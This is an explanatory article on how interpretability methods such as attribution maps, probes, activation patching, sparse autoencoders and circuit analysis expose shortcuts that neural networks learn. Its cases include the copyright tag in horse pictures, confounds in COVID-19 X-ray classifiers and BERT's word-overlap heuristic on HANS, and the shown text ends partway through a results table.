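# Using interpretability to find the shortcuts that AI models learn in place of the intended computation

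## What a learned shortcut is, and how researchers look for one inside a model

Developers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rule it follows. They choose a structure, collect inputs with the correct outputs, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the correct ones. They usually have a rule in mind, called the *intended computation*. For example, an image classifier should recognise the animal, and a language model given a sum should add. Training often doesn't enforce the intended computation, because several different rules can produce the right answers on the same examples.

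A *shortcut* is a learned rule that gives the same answers as the intended rule on the training data but different answers on other inputs. For instance, one image classifier identified horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. The tag is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A *heuristic* is a simple local rule that favours certain answers and is often but not always right. A shortcut can be a single heuristic or a *bag of heuristics*, many small rules whose contributions add up to an answer without following a single procedure. The neurons that some language models use for arithmetic work this way.

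### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Suppose a model is trained to label 1,000 pictures, 500 of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. It could learn to use the animal's shape (rule A) or the ground (rule B), and either rule would give the right label a probability of 0.99 for every picture. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right label, averaged over the pictures. Training works by lowering this loss, which is −ln 0.99, or about 0.010, for both rules.

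Given a picture of a cow on sand, rule A still puts 0.99 on "cow", but rule B puts 0.99 on "camel" and 0.01 on "cow", for a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If this had been the 1,001st training picture, it would have raised rule B's average loss from 0.010 to about 0.015 and left rule A's unchanged. One picture is therefore enough to separate the rules in principle, though in practice a network could also keep rule B and memorise the one exception.

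Real networks behave much like rule B. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that did well on cows in grassland but failed on cows at the beach, and one that labelled a green hillside without any animals a "herd of grazing sheep". The paper also describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the positions were varied.

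Memorisation is a different fault. A network that had only stored the 1,000 pictures would fail on a new picture of a cow on grass, so a test on held-out pictures from the same collection would expose it. Rule B passes that test and fails only on an *out-of-distribution test*, whose inputs come from a different source or arrangement than the training data. Geirhos and colleagues classify learned rules by this difference. Overfitted rules work only on the training set, shortcuts also work on held-out data of the same kind, and the intended rule still works when the data change.

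A strange mechanism is a shortcut if, on some input, it gives a different answer from the intended rule. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. If the network's makers wanted correct sums, this is an unfamiliar way of doing what they intended. The paper also mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That is a shortcut, because a fish in water has no fingers around it.

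Networks often learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, which Geirhos and colleagues explain with the "principle of least effort", a phrase borrowed from linguistics. They say that what is easy for a network depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. The network that learned the corners had connections from every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut. The loss function matters because cross-entropy leaves little to gain once a simple predictor works. When the loss is already 0.010, learning the shape of a cow barely reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimisation method, also favours simple functions. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because large collections contain the same regularities. The principle describes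 shortcuts after the fact better than it predicts them, because without a separate measure of how easy a rule is to learn, nobody can say beforehand which one a network will learn.

### What testing from outside leaves open

Photos of cows on sand can expose a model that recognises cows by the ground beneath them, but someone has to suspect the ground before running that test. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which was puzzling because rats barely have colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost their skill once the experimenters thought to control for smell. Broader tests, such as blurred or noisy versions of ordinary pictures, can catch a shortcut that nobody suspected, but a drop in accuracy does not reveal which feature the model relied on. Passing a test shows only that the model avoids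 the failures that test covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models with identical outputs may run quite different computations, one robust and one brittle.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to show on a small scale why it is useful to look inside a model. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They trained one copy with the schema, the list of the database's tables and columns, so it could look up the right names. The other copy was trained without the schema but still got 93.5% of the names right on the test set, compared with 99.1% for the copy with the schema. The researchers then changed a word in the schema and checked whether each model's preferred answer depended on that word through a consistent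 place in the network. The copy trained with the schema passed this check on 76 of 100 prompt pairs, and the other copy passed on 59.

That is weaker support than it may seem. A model that was never trained on a schema should fail most of the time, but this one passed more than half the time. Looking inside a model also does not make up for a badly chosen score. A stricter outside measure, the share of whole queries exactly right, had already separated the two copies by 94.0% to 72.1%, a wider gap than the internal test gave.

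Behavioural tests and internal analysis are better treated as complementary, as they are in *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests. There, a test finds a pattern, and internal analysis shows how the model produces it. When looking for shortcuts, researchers can also start with internal analysis to identify a suspect feature, then use an out-of-distribution test to confirm or refute the suspicion. Internal analysis takes far more computing and researcher time than scoring outputs, and it requires access to the model's activations.

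### The parts of a transformer

Most language models that researchers have examined for shortcuts are transformers. A transformer turns each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds to these numbers. The running total at a given position is the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory, because later layers can use what earlier layers added.

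A layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. When a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" comes to the word "Aunt" again, certain heads find the earlier "Aunt" and carry "Sally" forward as a likely next word. The other component, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately: it expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result again. Each entry of the longer list is an *MLP neuron*. If h stands for the residual stream, then, leaving out some rescaling,

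h after the layer = h before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score called a *logit* for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. An *activation* is any number or list of numbers that the model computes along the way for a given input. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, a researcher can split a logit, at least approximately, into the contributions of individual heads and neurons.

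### Represented, used, or responsible for most of the behaviour

Finding a spurious feature among a model's activations shows that the model represents the feature, but not that the model uses it, or that the feature explains most of the behaviour, which is a much stronger claim. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the tools differ in which claims they can support.

Researchers often start with an *attribution map*, a picture or list that shows how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A common way to make one is to compute how strongly the output would change with a small change in each pixel or token. If the map for a cow picture put all its weight on the grass, that would strongly suggest the model relies on the grass, even if nobody had suspected it beforehand. This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give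 quite different maps for the same prediction, and that some maps hardly respond to changes in the model's parameters, as a map that explains the model should. Even a good map doesn't show what the model does with the grass.

To show that a model *represents* a feature, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the model's activations. For the cow classifier, they would record its activations on a set of pictures and train the probe to predict "grass" or "sand". Accurate predictions on new pictures show that the activations contain this information. However, a flexible probe can learn the task itself, so a careful experimenter also trains it on random labels and reports the difference in accuracy. If every cow in the probe's training pictures stands on grass, the probe may be detecting the cow rather than the grass, and only pictures in which the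 two appear separately can show which it detects. A probe also cannot show that the model uses a feature, because a classifier that relies entirely on shape may still carry the colour of the ground in its activations.

The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. For example, when a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the end. This helps researchers find the depth at which an answer takes shape. But middle layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode well, and, as with a probe, the later layers may not use a token that the lens can read.

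To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on the model's computation. In *activation patching*, a researcher saves an activation from a run on one input, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second input, and measures how the output changes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the measure is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose this is −3 for the singular and +3 for the plural. If patching one neuron from the plural run into the singular run raises the measure from −3 to −0.5, that neuron accounts for 2.5 of the 6 points between the two inputs. This is causal evidence, but only for this pair of inputs. The inputs must differ in little besides the feature under study, or another difference could be responsible for the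 effect. For example, if a researcher patched activations from a picture of a camel on sand into a run on a picture of a cow on grass, the effect could come from either the animal or the background.

*Ablation* is a cruder method. Researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and check how well the model performs without it. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needs the component. No drop does not prove that the component is unimportant, because other components may do the same job. A drop can also be misleading. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists the existing objections to replacing activations with averages, including that it can push the model into states it never enters in normal operation and that it removes variation on which performance depends.

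What should one patch or ablate? Single neurons are awkward units, since many respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* offers another set of units. It is a network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error.

The v's are fixed directions, the f's measure how strongly each one is present, b is a constant, and training pushes most of the f's to zero. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation had entries. A researcher then names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strong, which can reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspected. These names are not fully reliable. A feature that appears to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature activates instead. Two autoencoders that differ only in their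 random starting point often share fewer than half their features. In the work of Marks and colleagues, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Finding a feature shows at most that the model represents something, and a researcher has to ablate or patch the feature to show that the model uses it.

### How much a circuit explains

The claim that a mechanism explains *most* of a behaviour concerns a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that carries out a given task. The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the performance is left. Marks and colleagues define this share, the *faithfulness* of the circuit, as

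F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over a dataset, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. For example, suppose m is the logit of "cow" minus the logit of "camel", averaged over pictures of cows. If the full model scores 6, the fully ablated model 1, and the circuit alone 5, then F = (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8.

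In the reverse test, which matters as much, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and put the new score into the same formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the result completeness and gives the ideal values as 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If the cow model without its circuit still scores 3, the formula gives (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.4. The circuit can do 80% of the job and the rest of the model can do 40% without it, so the two overlap in some of the work they can do. Circuits should also be compared with chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random selections of the same size, and every circuit ranks above all 100.

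Published values of F vary widely. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Marks and colleagues wanted a diagram small enough to read, and their 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement in a small language model had a faithfulness of 0.21. The mechanism in the diagram may well be real, but about four fifths of the performance lies outside it. F can also exceed 1, so it is not strictly a share. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit, meaning that the components outside it, on balance, worked against the measured answer. The value also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found systematically lower scores for the same circuit when the missing parts were replaced with activations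 from other inputs instead of averages.

Most important for shortcuts, F compares a circuit with the model, not with the intended computation. A circuit that relies on the colour of the ground would be perfectly faithful to a model that does the same. If the dataset contains only cows on grass, a circuit that relies on the ground and one that relies on the cow's shape could both score close to 1 in the same model, because either is enough to get the right answer on those pictures. To find out which one determines the model's answer when they disagree, the researcher still needs a picture of a cow on sand.

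## Image classifiers that read tags and hospital marks

The classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand speech and do arithmetic. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was picking up the answers from the questioners' faces, and failed when he couldn't see a face. "Clever Hans" is now another name for a model that relies on a shortcut.

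### The tag in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The intended computation was to tell whether a photograph contains a horse. Their classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than a deep neural network. It describes the edges in small patches of the picture, summarises those descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. For comparison, they took a deep network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC pictures.

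The network was clearly better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0% for the Fisher vector model. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%, so the Fisher vector model's horse score gave no sign of a problem.

To see what each model relied on, the researchers made attribution maps by *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). Instead of measuring the effect of small changes to each pixel, LRP divides up the score that the model actually gave. It starts at the output and works backwards, splitting each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

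Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and Rⱼ is the share that unit j has already received. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Each unit passes its whole share to its inputs, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the output score.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's maps were strongest in the lower left corner, where some of the pictures had a copyright tag. People had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tag, but when the researchers checked the dataset, they found it in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from one online archive of horse photographs.

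Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse there too. These edits are convincing causal evidence for the pictures concerned, but the researchers didn't report the effect of such edits across the whole dataset. They did find that, across the test set, the Fisher vector model detected considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, with little difference for the network.

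Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the linear classifier learned to use the tag, though they tested neither. The first is that summarising parts of the picture separately made it easy for the classifier to give one corner a large weight. The second is that the network had also learned from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had features for horse-like animals.

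### Sorting the maps by machine

The tag appeared in a fifth of the pictures, so it can't account for most of the model's correct answers. Finding out what else the model used would have meant looking through hundreds of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy).

SpRAy takes the LRP maps for all the pictures of a class and shrinks them to a common size, here 20 by 20 cells. It links each map to the maps most like it and records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the eigenvalues of

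L = D − W

show how the maps group together. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually touch, so in practice the researchers look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (They used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.) A person then looks at each group and decides what its maps have in common.

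The analysis found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector model. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two. Those two were separate because the tag sat in a different place in upright and wide pictures. The same analysis found only one group in the photographs themselves and only one in the network's maps, so the four groups came from how the Fisher vector model classified the pictures, not from how they looked.

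People had already found the tag by looking at maps, so SpRAy's rediscovery of it was mainly a check on the method. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence for SpRAy, because it found a pattern in their maps that manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed. The deep network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating the pixels at its border. For a plane in the sky, this produces a smooth blue band, and SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps that were strongest on the band. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's aeroplane score, although the network still relied mainly on the planes. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it probably works best on artefacts that stay in the same place from picture to picture.

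### Chest X-rays

Shortcuts can do more harm in medical systems than in a horse detector that reads tags. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine deep learning systems meant to recognise COVID-19 from changes in the lungs. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had assembled the training data, which they said created a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts.

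Early in the pandemic there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers combined them with large older collections of X-rays from other patients. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) later put together a dataset of this kind for *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. All 272 positive training images came from a collection on GitHub. Of the 2,720 negative ones, 2,552 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 168 from GitHub. A model that answered "COVID-19" for every GitHub image would be right on 94% of the training set without using the lungs.

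Many features of an X-ray can reveal where it came from. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position and text written on the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one property, and found that sharpness and contrast separated COVID-positive from COVID-negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset. Diagnostic models trained on COVIDx could therefore have used these properties as a shortcut, but the result doesn't show that any particular model did.

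DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at another hospital, the usual safeguard, isn't enough, because the shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients lying down, for example, a model that relies on the patient's position will do well at both.

### Models trained without labels

The models described so far learned from labelled pictures. Many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a very large collection without class labels. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions. Such a model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's *representation*, and the developer trains a small classifier that takes this list as input.

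Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on the representation of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images in the test set (40%) as COVID-19.

They then examined PubMedCLIP itself with BiLRP, an extension of LRP. BiLRP measures the similarity of two pictures by the dot product of their representations and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each picture. In their examples, two COVID-19 X-rays came out as similar because both had writing on them. The analysis did not require diagnoses or knowledge of where the pictures came from. However, the researchers did not erase the writing and retest, so its role in the false alarms is an inference.

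They did run such a test on ordinary photographs. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two other models trained without labels, did not use the logo, and their accuracy barely fell. But on pictures of fish, these two models responded mostly to the people in the picture and hardly to the fish. When the test included only pictures with people, rebalanced across the kinds of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

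Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture helps with this, so CLIP learns to represent text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and they can often do this using only a person in the middle of the photograph.

Anyone who builds on such a model inherits its representation. If the representation has a lot of information about people and little about fish, a fish classifier built on it will tend to rely on the people in the pictures. Whether this causes errors depends on the new task. The classifier can do well for a long time if the people happen to correlate with the correct labels. The developer may also be unable to correct the original model, and retraining it is expensive, so a flawed model can stay in use after the flaw is known.

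One of their cases was a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compared each product photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless products. Its maps showed some reliance on irrelevant background. The researchers split the maps into coarse and fine patterns and found that this reliance came mostly from fine-grained noise. A better method of resizing the photographs smoothed the noise away, which raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%.

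### Would anyone have noticed?

In most of these cases, someone had to notice something odd in a map, which is easier when they already suspect a tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanation methods also help people who don't already suspect a shortcut.

The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which one each faulty model used. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the same artefact to pictures from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

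They compared the attribution maps of the faulty and normal models with a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results of four attribution methods for bone age with the planted tag:

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged pictures, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
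| Faulty model against normal model, on pictures without the tag | 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. But they also highlighted it to a fair degree for models that ignored it, so a bright spot on a tag does not prove that the model uses the tag. This is a good reason to trust the edited horse pictures more than the maps. When the background was blurred, none of the four methods reliably showed the problem, even to someone who knew what to look for.

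Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, some of whom saw explanations and some only the model's predictions, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the only group to reject it, with a median rating of 2, was the one that used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses.

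Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a simple test, maps of random noise scored above 0.96 on all of them. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. With 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each artefact, their classifier judged unseen models correctly from attribution maps 72 to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes, and at least 98% of the time on another. It did better than chance even on pictures without the artefact, where a person could see nothing wrong. The maps therefore do contain information about the fault, but the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted artefact, far more than the user in Adebayo's experiment had.

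The hardest comparison in the table uses only pictures without the tag. But a model can only learn a tag that is in its training data, so in practice anyone who has that data can make maps for all of it, including the pictures with the tag. SpRAy, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, does this. With the padded aeroplanes, people looking at maps missed the artefact, as Adebayo and colleagues would predict, but sorting the maps by machine exposed it. A blurred background would still be difficult to detect, because a map shows which part of a picture the model used, but not which feature of that part.

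Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for suspicious features inside the model instead. They studied vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and together reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones, so the learned weights show how strongly one feature acts on another. The researchers looked for features that act strongly on the concept for a class but seldom appear with it in a varied set of pictures. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had already reported both, which supports the method, but it has not yet been shown to find anything new.

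### Repairs

The most direct fix is to clean the images. The quality-control pipeline for chest X-rays computes statistics for a whole collection and picks out images for a person to review. Careful selection can also work. The study that found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. But such checks cover only the properties that someone has thought to test. For the defect detector, a new resizing method had lowered the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80. Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every image before the model received it, which raised the score to 0.93.

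Other repairs leave the images alone and change the model's activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, treat an artefact as a direction in the activations of a classifier and suppress it. If h is an activation and v the direction of the artefact, the basic operation is

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

which removes the part of h that lies along v and keeps the rest. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a version of this on CLIP, which can misclassify a picture when someone adds a misleading word to it. They estimate v from the difference between activations on pictures with and without the word, and apply the correction only within the circuit that carries the effect. The weak point of this kind of repair is the estimate of v. If the direction also carries information about the object, the model loses that too.

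Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 85%. Because they changed the underlying model, any classifier built on it benefits. However, the change may hurt later uses that need CLIP to read, such as recognising a street sign.

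Chen and colleagues tested their features on Waterbirds, a dataset in which landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds on water. A classifier built on CLIP was right on 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land, the worst group. The researchers listed the features important for training pictures with a water background and those important for pictures with a land background. They assumed that features on both lists related to the bird and that features on only one list related to the background, then ablated the background features. Accuracy rose to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell to 95% for landbirds on land. The best competing method, in which a person chose the background concepts to remove, reached 60% on the worst group.

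The method needs no retraining or hand-picked features, but someone must first suspect the background and sort the pictures by it. Some of the gain could also come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird". Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features shifted the answers towards "landbird", with accuracy of 100% on landbirds on land and 22% on waterbirds on land, so ablation can shift the answers even when the features are chosen at random. A shift towards "waterbird" would reduce accuracy most on landbirds on water, a group for which Chen and colleagues give no figure.

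## Sentence classifiers that count shared words

One of the best-studied shortcuts that text classifiers learn comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "The doctor saw the president yesterday", then "The doctor saw the president" follows, and the right label is *entailment*. "The president saw the doctor" does not follow, because the president may not have noticed the doctor. The intended computation therefore has to track who did what to whom. A model could instead answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This *lexical-overlap* shortcut labels both hypotheses as entailment, which is wrong for the second.

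### The HANS test

Many NLI models were trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 were labeled entailment and only 261 had another label. In 133 of those 261, only the premise had a negation, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle these 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation, while still using shared words to predict entailment elsewhere.

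McCoy and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test called HANS to separate the shortcut from the intended rule. Its 30,000 pairs come from 30 sentence templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. Half the pairs are entailments. They tested four models, and the best was BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text at once instead of from left to right. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it correctly labeled at least 95% of the entailments in each of three groups of templates, but only 4 to 16% of the non-entailments. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the president.

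The sentences were a fair test. Crowd workers got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, so they did not favour "entailment" as BERT did. BERT also seemed to have the necessary grammar, since earlier work had shown that the same version could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably represented subjects and objects, but that training on MNLI had done too little to make it use them for inference.

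These results are from 2019, but some later models show the same imbalance. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model about sixty times the size of BERT, scored 98.9% on the entailments and 42.3% on the rest.

### Nine heads that every subnetwork shared

HANS shows that BERT behaves as if it counted shared words. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for the components responsible. They trained BERT on MNLI for five passes through the data. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off early. Its accuracy on some HANS templates began to rise much later, and reached 86.7% on swapped subjects and objects. They focused on the four templates where BERT did best, so their findings concern a model that had partly learned the intended rule.

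Their method was pruning, which means removing components while trying to keep the model's behaviour the same. They gave each attention head and each MLP layer a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with its average over the training data. They froze BERT's own parameters and adjusted only these numbers, to minimise

D + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the full model's. The share of components removed is t, the target share is s, and the procedure adjusts the two λ's to keep t close to s. At the end, the researchers rounded every number to 0 or 1. The search depends on random choices, so they ran it twelve times for each target. No run removed an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differed only in their heads.

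With a pruning target of 50%, all twelve subnetworks came within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores differed widely. One scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects but 18.0% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the artist slept. Another scored 19.5% on the first type and 50.2% on the second. With a target of 70%, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the HANS non-entailment examples. Anyone who prunes a model to save computing power and tests it only on ordinary data could therefore remove much of what it had learned beyond the shortcut.

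One possible explanation was that BERT contained separate subnetworks that competed during training, some using the shortcut and others the intended rule. Researchers had explained delayed learning in small networks trained on arithmetic this way. If this were true of BERT, the subnetworks should share few attention heads, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model's performance should shrink once the intended rule becomes dominant.

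Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, whereas even twelve random subnetworks at the 70% target would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. The same nine heads appeared in subnetworks from just before BERT began to improve on HANS. As BERT improved, it took a larger subnetwork to match its performance on HANS. BERT seems to have learned a small set of simple heads first and then added others. Differences in which added heads they keep would explain why subnetworks generalise to different templates.

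The researchers called the nine heads the *heuristic core*. Four attend mostly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. The rest attend to the previous word, the next word or the token that separates the sentences.

They repeated the search on QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to recognise paraphrases. Word overlap is a possible shortcut here too, but it fails on pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" Eight heads appeared in every QQP subnetwork, and five of these were also among the nine for MNLI. BERT may have had heads for matching words before it was trained on either task, though the researchers did not test this.

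### What happened without each head

If the nine heads served only the shortcut, removing them should make BERT better on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues ablated each head in the full model, with these results (accuracy in %; "4.0" means layer 4, head 0):

| Head removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Extra phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw…") | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb ("believed that…") |
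|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| 2.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| 2.5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| 3.7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| 3.11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| 4.0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| 8.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| 8.11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 9.9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
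| 10.10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

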